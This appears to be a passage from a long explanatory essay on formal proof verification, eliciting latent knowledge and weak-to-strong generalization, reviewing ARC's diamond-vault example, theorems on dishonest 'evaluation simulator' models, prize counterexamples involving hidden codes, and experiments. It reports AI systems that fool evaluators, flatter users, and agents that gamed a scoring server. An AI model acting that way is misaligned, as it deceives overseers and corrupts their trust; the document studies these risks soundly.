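They had more to correct in the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups don't break down into smaller groups, and the classification lists all the finite ones. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced that the company's staff and dozens of AI agents had formalized it in Lean in 24 days, in about 43.1 million lines.

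In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report many small errors in the published work and 34 deviations serious enough to need resolving. The largest concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they avoided by taking a different route. The list of finite simple groups was correct, but experts had accepted some arguments for it that did not work as written.

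These proofs are far longer than the ones people wrote. The ratio of the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026). Axiom's proof has nearly 2,900 lines of Lean for each printed page, a factor of about 70 if a page holds 40 lines. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes another Axiom project, in which agents turned the 7,654 pages of a reference work on algebraic geometry into about 16 million lines, a factor of about 50. The length matters less than it would for a human referee, because a computer checks the proof.

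Software has been harder to verify. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system. In October, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude, in a project with Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

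The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into theorems that cover every input up to a set size. Testing could not do this, because there are 256¹⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁴⁰, possible inputs of just 100 bytes. One bug found this way, in an image decoder, required an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory to trigger, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Claude fixed some of the bugs and then proved the theorems for the repaired code.

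Rice's theorem was no obstacle, because Claude only had to find proofs for 239 specific entry points, the places where a test calls a library. RBC-Ukraine notes that the guarantees cover only single-threaded programs compiled in one particular way for RISC-V processors and running in a model of Linux. A phone with another type of processor runs different machine code, which the proofs don't cover. The theorems are also only about crashes and memory errors, so an image decoder could satisfy all of them and still display every photograph incorrectly.

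### From the formal statement to the intended concept

For a definition to produce labels in this way, somebody first has to write it in a form a program can use. The classification of finite simple groups was stated in such a form well before its proof was. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented the theorem in Lean, using a special axiom that allowed proofs to be left out. Ordinary software often has no formal statement of what it should do, and nobody knows how to write a formal definition for concepts like a sincere apology. Even with a formal definition, a program can't produce labels without the facts the definition refers to. "An even number of people sneezed in London" is easy to write in symbols, but to label it true or false for 3 May 1300, a program would need the number of people who sneezed there that day.

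The check also has to be practical to run, and so does producing the evidence it checks. A prototype called FlashProve generates a mathematical proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a customer can check the proof for a reply of about a thousand tokens, or word fragments, in 17 seconds. Producing the proof takes the provider about 72 times as much computation as producing the reply alone. The customer learns only which model answered, though they probably cared more about whether the answer was correct.

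The hardest requirement to check is that the formal statement matches what people meant, because no program has access to their intent. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Five outside physicists spent about two weeks assessing it. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean version corresponded to the actual problem, and stated that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof. They relied on the computer to check the logic. Similarly, on Lean's public leaderboard, people review each new problem and a program checks the solutions.

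Comparing statements is easier than comparing proofs, but it isn't trivial. Stating the classification of finite simple groups requires defining every entry on the list. If a definition is too narrow and leaves out a real group, the theorem becomes false, and the agents will search for a proof that doesn't exist. A definition that is too broad makes the theorem easier to prove, and nothing alerts anyone to the error.

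In verified software, the program that runs may also not match the program in the proof. FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and its developers don't promise that the three agree. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified compression program and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, which the proof didn't cover.

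A correct proof can lead to a wrong label if the definition it uses is wrong. For example, someone who remembers that trial division can stop at the square root might write this definition of "prime" for a proof checker: a whole number n greater than 1 is prime if no whole number d greater than 1, with d × d < n, divides n. The < should be ≤. Under this definition, 91 is correctly labeled not prime, because 7 × 7 is less than 91 and 7 divides 91. For 49, the only numbers to check are 2 to 6, because 7 × 7 is not less than 49. None of them divides 49, so 49 counts as prime.

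A model can formally prove the wrong statement, and the checker will accept the proof because every step is valid. Running the proof through several independent kernels will not help, since they would all check the same statement. If accepted proofs earn a reward, training will also reinforce the mistake.

The definition is wrong only for squares of primes, such as 4, 9, 25 and 49. Anyone who tries to prove it equivalent to Mathlib's definition will get stuck on these numbers, and anyone who tests it on 2, 3, 4 and so on will notice the problem at the third number. But only 168 such squares are below a million, so a random sample of a hundred numbers from that range would contain none of them more than 98% of the time.

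## What goes wrong when labels come from people who cannot apply the concept?

A program can test whether a number such as 49 is prime. Developers usually get labels from people when a concept can't be checked this way, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes what can go wrong when those people fully understand a concept but can't always tell whether it applies. It is still the main statement of the problem.

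### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI system runs a vault to protect a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but the vault has so much machinery that nobody can follow everything the system does with it. The system includes a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People judge many of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video that model would rate highly.

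This search can find a bad plan, such as putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera or swapping the diamond for a glass copy, because the resulting video is just as reassuring as one in which the diamond stays where it is.

Christiano and colleagues stress that the facts in question are not philosophically difficult. Anyone can understand what it means for a camera to show what is really happening in a room, but people can't tell from the video whether it does. The predictor seems to contain that information, because it couldn't correctly predict the video from a tampered camera without taking the tampering into account.

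That argument is stronger for the camera than for the diamond. Once a thief has rigged the camera to always show a safe diamond, a predictor can predict the video correctly without working out whether the theft happens. But people who learned that the camera no longer showed the room would already know enough to reject the plan.

To get at this information, developers could attach a "reporter" to the predictor. This is an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for people to notice. They would hope that a reporter that learns to answer these cases correctly will also answer correctly when a stronger system does things nobody can follow.

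Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

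If a thief takes the diamond in full view, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the thief hides the theft behind a picture, the translator still answers that it is gone, but the simulator answers that it is safe, because a person would think so.

### Twenty wrong labels

Suppose people label 1,000 videos from the vault, and the predictor correctly represents what happened in each one. The diamond stays in the vault in 700 videos, and somebody takes it in the other 300. If all the labels are correct, both reporters' answers match all 1,000, so the labels do not favour either reporter.

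Now suppose that in 20 of the thefts the thief leaves a glass copy behind, and the labellers mistake it for the diamond.

| Videos | What happened | Label | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | The diamond stayed | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 280 | A thief visibly took it | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| 20 | A thief left a glass copy | Safe (wrong) | Gone | Safe |

The simulator still matches all 1,000 labels, while the translator disagrees with the 20 that are wrong. Suppose both assign a probability of 95% to each of their answers. With the logarithmic loss from the example of 91, the translator's average loss is (980 × 0.05 + 20 × 3.0) / 1,000, or about 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the simulator. Training therefore favours the simulator, although only 2% of the labels are wrong.

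This example assumes that the labellers' mistakes follow a pattern. If they had pressed the wrong button 20 times at random, a simulator could not have predicted when, and both reporters would have missed the same 20 labels. But anyone who knows how people judge videos can predict that they will miss a good glass copy. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about models that flatter their users. If a simple bad habit fits a lot of the feedback, training tends to produce it.

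A translator with one exception, "call glass copies diamonds", would match all 1,000 labels, including the 20 wrong ones, just as a full simulator would. It would also still report other kinds of tampering. But each further blind spot in the labels would require another exception, and with enough of them, a model of the labellers would be simpler than the list of exceptions.

Christiano and colleagues think developers have several promising ways to deal with wrong labels. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that an alternative is better. They could train an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, and leave out cases that then seem doubtful. They could also find the few labels with an unusually large effect on the reporter, and recheck or discard them.

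The labels would still have to be very accurate. If training a reporter takes 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is acceptable. If it takes a billion, the rate may have to be near one in a billion.

Developers can also get labels from somebody who knows more than the person watching the video. For example, a human operator could try to fool the watcher and then label the case truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that people could think of, and the operator exploits number 9 while the watcher checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the watcher will get this case wrong.

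But a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100, will get it right. It will also match the translator on every other case a human operator can devise, and then fail when a stronger system exploits physics that no human knows. AI systems could help people understand more, but the same problem would return in cases beyond their improved understanding.

### Honest answers and true answers

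Friedl and colleagues use their distinction between observable and latent facts to give the argument about simulators a mathematical form.

They represent the situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. One variable, Y, is the fact in question, such as whether a piece of code is correct. Others are the model's answer D, the evaluator's verdict E and the reward. The reward is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise, so Y can affect it only through the evaluator.

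An answer is truthful if it equals the real value of Y. It is honest if it is the most probable value of Y according to the model's own representation of the world, given what the model observes. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong and the referee repeats their call, the referee's decision is honest but not truthful.

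Another referee wrongly believes that the linesmen take bribes, and so overrules a correct call. That decision is honest too, although the referee had all the information needed to get it right.

Developers usually can't see what a model represents as true, so they can't reward honesty directly. But the paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable model's best guesses are correct whenever its observations determine the answer. Honest and truthful answers are then the same, so developers might hope to train an honest model by rewarding true answers.

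Theorem 5.1 shows how this can fail when the evaluator makes what the paper calls learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable if, given everything the model observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the verdict most likely to be correct. Suppose a model can recognise a certain timing bug, and an engineer approves 90% of the programs that contain it. The model earns the most reward by calling all of those programs correct.

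If the engineer approves only 30% of them, and nothing the model observes shows which, its best answer is still "incorrect". The engineer's mistakes are then noise, and don't make honesty a losing strategy. (A model that reports probabilities under the logarithmic loss would be different. Its loss would be lowest if it gave "correct" a probability of 30%, even for a program that it represented as certainly broken.)

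The theorem covers robustly capable models, which earn the highest possible expected reward in every training environment. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such model is dishonest. The theorem also assumes that the model's answers affect only its reward and that the best way to answer depends on the environment. The result holds for almost all diagrams that meet these conditions.

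The paper also assumes that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch, where their categories differ.

I would read the theorem more narrowly than its wording suggests.

It calls every such model an evaluation simulator, but the proof only shows that the model gives the evaluator's answer where the evaluator is predictably wrong. A model that copied the engineer's mistakes about timing bugs but was honest about everything else would also get the maximum score in training. And a real model that scores slightly below the maximum may be completely honest.

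### Perfect labels and indifferent training

Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer correctly labels a set of programs, and a model learns to predict the labels. The model then has to judge programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

The proof compares two goals, giving the correct answer and giving the engineer's answer. Both reward the same answers on the training programs. A model that always gives the engineer's answer therefore does perfectly in training, but then approves the subtly faulty programs. If the training method does not favor one model over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce this model instead of an honest one.

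The theorem follows almost immediately from the paper's definition of "indifferent". A method is indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. If a method is indifferent between an honest model and a simulator, the developers can't be certain of getting the honest one. The theorem would still be true if only one training run in a million produced a simulator.

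The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model. But a method that scores only behaviour can still favour one solution over another, because training algorithms reach some solutions more easily than others. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks learn simpler functions earlier in training. That tendency might favour the translator if translating is simpler than simulating, but it would make the problem worse if simulating is simpler.

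So the theorem proves there is a risk, but not how large it is. In experiments, strong models avoid some of their weak supervisors' errors and copy others, which suggests real training does not consistently favour either kind of reporter.

### Penalties for simulators

Developers could try to favour the translator by adding a penalty (a regulariser) that is larger for simulators. Christiano and colleagues test such ideas on paper, as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would produce a bad reporter. One plausible counterexample, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject a method, because they want a method that works in the worst case.

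The builder might start by penalising complexity, to favour a translator over a simulator. A translator only has to specify how each human concept corresponds to something in the predictor, while a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the translator may have to become more complex as the predictor does, and the simulator can stay the same size, so the penalty could end up favouring the simulator.

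Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They imagine people who see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of moving objects, while the predictor tracks every cell. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, while the simulator only has to store how the objects behave. The simulator may therefore be the simpler program if the objects are large enough.

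Penalising computation time seems more promising, since the translator can reuse much of the computation the predictor has already done. But reading the answer from a predictor with 10¹³ variables might take a lot of computation, while simulating a person does not necessarily take more as the predictor grows. The report leaves open whether cleverly chosen, difficult training cases could give the translator a lasting advantage.

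Developers could also penalise reporters that rely on the predictor's later calculations, because the predictor can calculate that a thief takes the diamond before it calculates what the final video will show. This penalty fails if a careful thief first makes sure that the camera will always show a safe diamond and only then decides whether to steal it. The predictor can then calculate what people will believe before it calculates what will happen to the diamond, so the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

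Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose that when the system takes a certain harmless-looking action, it tampers with the camera 49% of the time and protects the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half of the videos. People think each of these outcomes has a 1% chance, so a simulator attributes about half of the safe-looking videos to each. It therefore reports tampering in about 25% of all cases, protection in another 25%, and hardly ever both.

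A translator would report 49% and 1%, without this strong tendency for one to exclude the other. Penalising the suspicious pattern would favour the translator, but a more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to remove the pattern. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, though they describe their argument as far from conclusive.

### The prize proposals

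In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for better ideas. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome all the counterexamples that ARC had already listed. ARC then found new counterexamples to the main families of winning proposals, including these:

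| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task | True answers contain useful information that the video lacks | Answers to questions people can't check could carry a hidden code |
| Require similar answers about similar situations | A simulator's answer changes abruptly when a theft becomes just too quick for the camera | If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
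| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | Losing details of the video makes it harder to simulate a viewer | The compressed version could record what people would believe |
| Alter the predictor's state to change one answer, then check the others | A translator's answers should change in ways that make causal sense | A reporter could detect the alteration and give the answers people would expect |

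Other entrants proposed training a series of reporters. The first would work with a predictor so simple that translating was the easiest way to answer. Developers would then improve the predictor in small steps, penalising large changes to the reporter at each step. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest.

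Its counterexample is a predictor that starts using a completely new prediction method alongside the old one. The reporter then needs a new part for the new method, and a simulator may be easier to add than a second translator.

Another idea was to train a model on judgements from increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The model might instead learn to simulate an evaluator who is better than any in the training data but still misses some tampering. Labelling each judgement with the evaluator's quality would help prevent this, but the model could then behave badly when asked to imitate an evaluator better than any that could have produced its data.

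Harris and colleagues tested a method close to this one. They trained a language model to judge whether a user's answers to one-digit addition problems were correct. The reward for wrongly agreeing with the user varied, and each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator could not be swayed, a setting it had never seen. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions of the evaluator. Three of the nine training runs did not produce the improvement.

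The experiment was easier than the vault problem because, for about half of the training range, the model earned more by rejecting a wrong answer than by accepting it. Rejecting it always earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5. The vault problem concerns tampering that none of the evaluators can detect, so no part of training would reward the model for reporting it.

Much like Theorem 5.2, ARC's counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it would fail with the models developers actually train. Most of them assume that simulating people is simpler or faster than translating, and some of the counterexamples to the prize-winning proposals need additional pessimistic assumptions.

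The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed its approach. In its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the task is still to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to understand why a model normally does well, and then to notice when it does well on a particular case for a different reason. But one of ARC's researchers reports in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

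Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. *Returning to ARC* describes the current plan, which is to find explanations of how a neural network produces its behaviour in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then design a better loss function. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

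## What do weak-to-strong experiments show about mislabelled concepts?

ARC's counterexamples describe ways a model could learn its labellers' mistakes. To test whether models really do this, researchers need a labeller who makes mistakes and a set of correct answers for comparison. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI set up such a test by using a small language model in place of the human labeller. Many researchers have since copied the design.

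### Performance gap recovered

The researchers start with questions that have known answers and split them in half. They train a small model on the correct answers to one half. This weak supervisor then labels the other half, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a much larger model, the student, on its labels. They also train a copy of the larger model on correct labels, and call its accuracy the strong ceiling. The student's score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

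PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran this experiment with GPT-2 as the supervisor and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B as the student. On science questions from the SciQ dataset, the supervisor was right 64.7% of the time, the student 77.9% and the strong ceiling 93.4%. The student gained 13.2 points out of a possible 28.7, so its PGR was 0.46. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and negative when it does worse.

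PGR can be positive even when the weak labels didn't help. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 85%, for a PGR of 0.4. If the larger model could already score 75% when asked the questions without training, training on the weak labels made it worse. OpenAI found that on chess puzzles, students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without that training. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by measuring gains relative to the strong model's score without training.

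### Language, chess and human preferences

OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The language tasks came from 22 datasets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. For the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best first move. In the third task, reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. Developers use reward models to score replies when they train a chatbot.

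| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most successful method | Result of that method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss | Median of nearly 0.8, up from about 0.25, with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Small steps, in which each model labels puzzles for the next larger one | Accuracy keeps rising with student size instead of levelling off |
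| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the replies, without the preferences | PGR about 0.1 to 0.2 higher |

The confidence loss trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the researchers gave the student's own answer a weight of 0.75 after the first fifth of training. The model that gave 91 a 5% chance of being prime, when its supervisor had labelled it "prime", would have its answer rounded to 0%. With that weight, its target is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 0%, or 25% instead of 100%, so it can go on answering "not prime".

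The rounding step relied on the researchers balancing the datasets so that about half the answers were "yes". They consider this practical only when there are few possible answers, so it doesn't suit choosing a chess move. They report the large gain from the confidence loss only for the language tasks.

The confidence loss also preserves the student's own mistakes. In Lang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 as supervisor, it raised PGR on SciQ from 0.46 to 0.61. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no reading questions, it lowered PGR from 0.04 to −0.11, leaving the student less accurate than GPT-2. With a better supervisor, it raised PGR on BoolQ as well, from 0.18 to 0.33.

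More recent methods have closed almost the whole gap, at least for small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days and reached 0.97.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable each weak label is. Suppose the strong model gives 91 a 20% chance of being prime. The supervisor labels 90% of primes "prime", but also 50% of composite numbers like 91. If it labels 91 "prime", the chance that 91 is prime is, by Bayes' rule, (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 31%. The student then trains on a 31% probability instead of the label "prime". The method estimates the supervisor's error rates from the weak labels and the strong model's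 answers, without any correct labels.

These methods don't always work on other tasks or models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, while the second best reached 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

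### Which mistakes students copy

If a supervisor is right on 70 yes-or-no questions out of 100 and the student gives the same answer on 85, they must share at least 15 mistakes. In all three kinds of task, OpenAI found that after ordinary training, students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. Some of the shared mistakes may be ones the student would have made anyway.

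Changes in accuracy during training give better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every training example once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 0.05 to PGR in reward modelling and 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models from limited data.

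The researchers then compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different mistakes. In one experiment, the supervisor used only some of the internal features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its labels exactly. The student hardly improved on them. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. If 30% of the labels on a group of similar questions are wrong at random, most will usually still be right, and a student that learns the pattern in the correct labels will ignore the wrong ones.

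Finally, the researchers made copying as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's verdict to each language question. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to the human simulator, though a model that has learned to predict people well enough may not need to be told the labeller's verdict.

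### Salience as an explanation

OpenAI suggests that the gains come from concepts the strong model already has. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably represents whether the code does what the user asked. The labels only have to indicate which concept the developers want. This should be easiest for a salient concept, one that the model represents prominently.

Several results fit this explanation. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in a prompt as after full training. The extra training on chatbot replies included no preferences, so it could improve reward modelling only by making relevant features more prominent or by familiarising the model with the replies.

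The researchers also tested whether training on weak labels makes a concept more salient. They used linear probes, which predict the answer from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. Probes trained on correct labels were right 72% of the time on average. After the researchers trained the model on weak labels, new probes reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct labels. So training on flawed labels made the correct concept easier to read from the activations. But training the probes still required correct labels, which people would not have for a concept they couldn't apply.

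But salience isn't needed to explain every gain, since a student can average out the teacher's random mistakes without already having the concept. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies linear regression in which teacher and student choose from the same set of formulas. If the teacher labels only a few inputs, the student can learn only part of the teacher's formula and may not pick up some of its errors. Once the number of independent inputs reaches the number of coefficients in the formula, the student reproduces the teacher exactly and gains nothing. So PGR alone can't show whether training drew out a concept the student already had or just filtered out noise.

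### What the theories add

In some theories, the student gains because it can't copy all of the teacher's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic inequality:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels, and ε is a correction term. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.10 and ε is negligible, then the student's error is at most 0.20. Results of this kind typically assume that the student can represent the truth. If the student also learns all of the teacher's mistakes, the misfit is zero and the inequality does not guarantee any improvement over the teacher.

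Other theories treat labels as clues to which concept the trainer wants. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) describe a small model instructed to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. After the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on such answers, it talked like a pirate but failed a simple request for rhymes that it had handled before this training. When they instead put some of the small model's answers in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the Billy the Kid question again, it named Newman, still in pirate style. Researchers call this label refinement because the strong model rewrites the weak labels before anyone trains on them.

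Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues proved in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) that refinement also has a limit. The strong model has to infer the intended concept from flawed examples, and may sometimes infer the wrong one. Suppose people who judge numbers by eye provide the examples, and the model uses "looks prime" instead of "prime" 20% of the time. It will then relabel 91 as "prime" about 20% of the time, however many numbers it relabels. In the same setting, ordinary training on weak labels also leaves an error that more data can't remove. An idealised procedure can recover the right answer by mathematically undoing the confusion between concepts, but they say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

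Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a more detailed account of how weak labels could draw out a concept. They represent each input as a point in d-dimensional space, where the score for a given task depends on a single direction. From its earlier training, the strong model has learned a smaller, s-dimensional subspace that contains this direction, but it hasn't learned the direction itself. The weak model, which has learned the direction, scores inputs drawn mostly from that subspace, and the strong model adjusts its weights after each score.

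They prove that this takes about s^1.5 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, the strong model needs about 1,000 inputs, while a learner that had to search the whole space would need at least about 10,000. Under certain conditions, the strong model also keeps what it learned about other tasks, which ordinary fine-tuning can destroy.

This result tells us less about mislabelled concepts than its account of latent knowledge might suggest, because it assumes that the weak model has already found nearly the right direction. It also doesn't guarantee that the strong model will get any closer. A supervisor that had learned "looks prime" would have a different direction, so the theorem wouldn't apply. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that earlier weak-to-strong research generally assumes clean data, although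 real supervisors often have systematic biases.

### Correct labels for easy cases

Developers could also keep only the labels they trust, which will mostly be for easy cases. According to *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), simply filtering out wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones.

Hase and colleagues tested how well models do on hard questions after training on easy ones. In most of their experiments, training on easy questions gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard questions gave. Their main model, Llama-2-70b, often needed only ten easy examples in its prompt. They conclude that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, although they couldn't rule out that it had seen some of the test questions before.

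Training on easy examples helped less when the gap in difficulty was larger. For college science and maths questions, eighth-grade examples produced 74% of the possible gain and third-grade examples produced 57%. OpenAI's chess models improved on average after training on easy puzzles, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than untrained models, and sometimes slightly worse.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are more pessimistic. They used the results of thousands of language models to estimate the difficulty of questions from six datasets, with a statistical model in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. They sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. The gains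 were mostly at neighbouring levels, and training sometimes made the models worse at more distant ones.

The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy problems helped with harder ones for every method tested except ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and that a form of reinforcement learning worked best.

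The two studies also defined "easy" differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade. Kordi and colleagues found that such measures were only weakly related to difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps, for example, had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty in one maths dataset and −0.08 in another. The cases that people find easy enough to label probably include many that are hard for models, so a model trained on those labels may not have to generalise as far as it did in Kordi and colleagues' tests.

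Correct labels for easy cases can fit more than one concept. For example, correct labels for the numbers from 13 to 38 fit both "prime" and "looks prime". Whether the student then correctly labels 39 and 91, which look prime but aren't, may depend on which concept is more salient.

### How the experiments differ from human supervision

The weak model in these experiments has no grasp of a definition separate from its ability to label instances. The researchers train it on correct labels, then train the strong model only on the labels it produces. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains that the weak model was originally meant to simulate a human expert at the task. A person who mislabels 91 but understands "prime" can also state the definition, decline to guess, or accept a correction when shown that 91 = 7 × 13. The experiments may therefore underestimate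 what people could teach a model.

The experiments may also overestimate it. The supervisor usually learns from correct labels for a random half of the questions, including hard ones, and nobody could provide those labels for a concept that people can't apply.

A strong model may also copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's, because language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of evidence about how people go wrong. OpenAI warns that its results may be too optimistic for this reason, and suggests testing with children as supervisors. In its experiments, students gained a lot when the supervisor's mistakes were random and almost nothing when the question included the supervisor's verdict. Human mistakes probably fall between these two cases in how easy they are to copy, but the experiments don't show where.

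People had already recorded answers for every concept in these tests. The strong model's original training data may have included similar questions and answers, which could make its knowledge unusually easy to draw out. OpenAI partly addressed this with image models that had never seen category labels. The supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. This suggests the gains don't depend on having seen the answers before, but people had still labelled the test images correctly.

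In reward modelling, the "correct" label is just what a person preferred. A perfect student would therefore predict every human judgement, as a human simulator does, so the task can't show whether a student would report a fact that people had missed.

Researchers also need the recorded answers to calculate PGR. The Claude agents could make unlimited submissions to a server that scored their predictions against the correct labels. The agents found shortcuts, such as always choosing the most common answer to a maths problem, which Anthropic detected and disqualified. Developers training a model on a concept nobody can apply would have no such score to help them improve a method or notice that it had failed.

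The experiments show that a model can become more accurate than the labels it learned from, and that the gain depends on both the number and the kind of mistakes in the labels. We can't predict from them what performance gap recovered (PGR) to expect with human supervisors, or tell from a high PGR which mistakes remain. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the PGR is 0.8, the student scores 84%. The 6 points between the student and the ceiling could all be cases where a good fake fools the supervisor.

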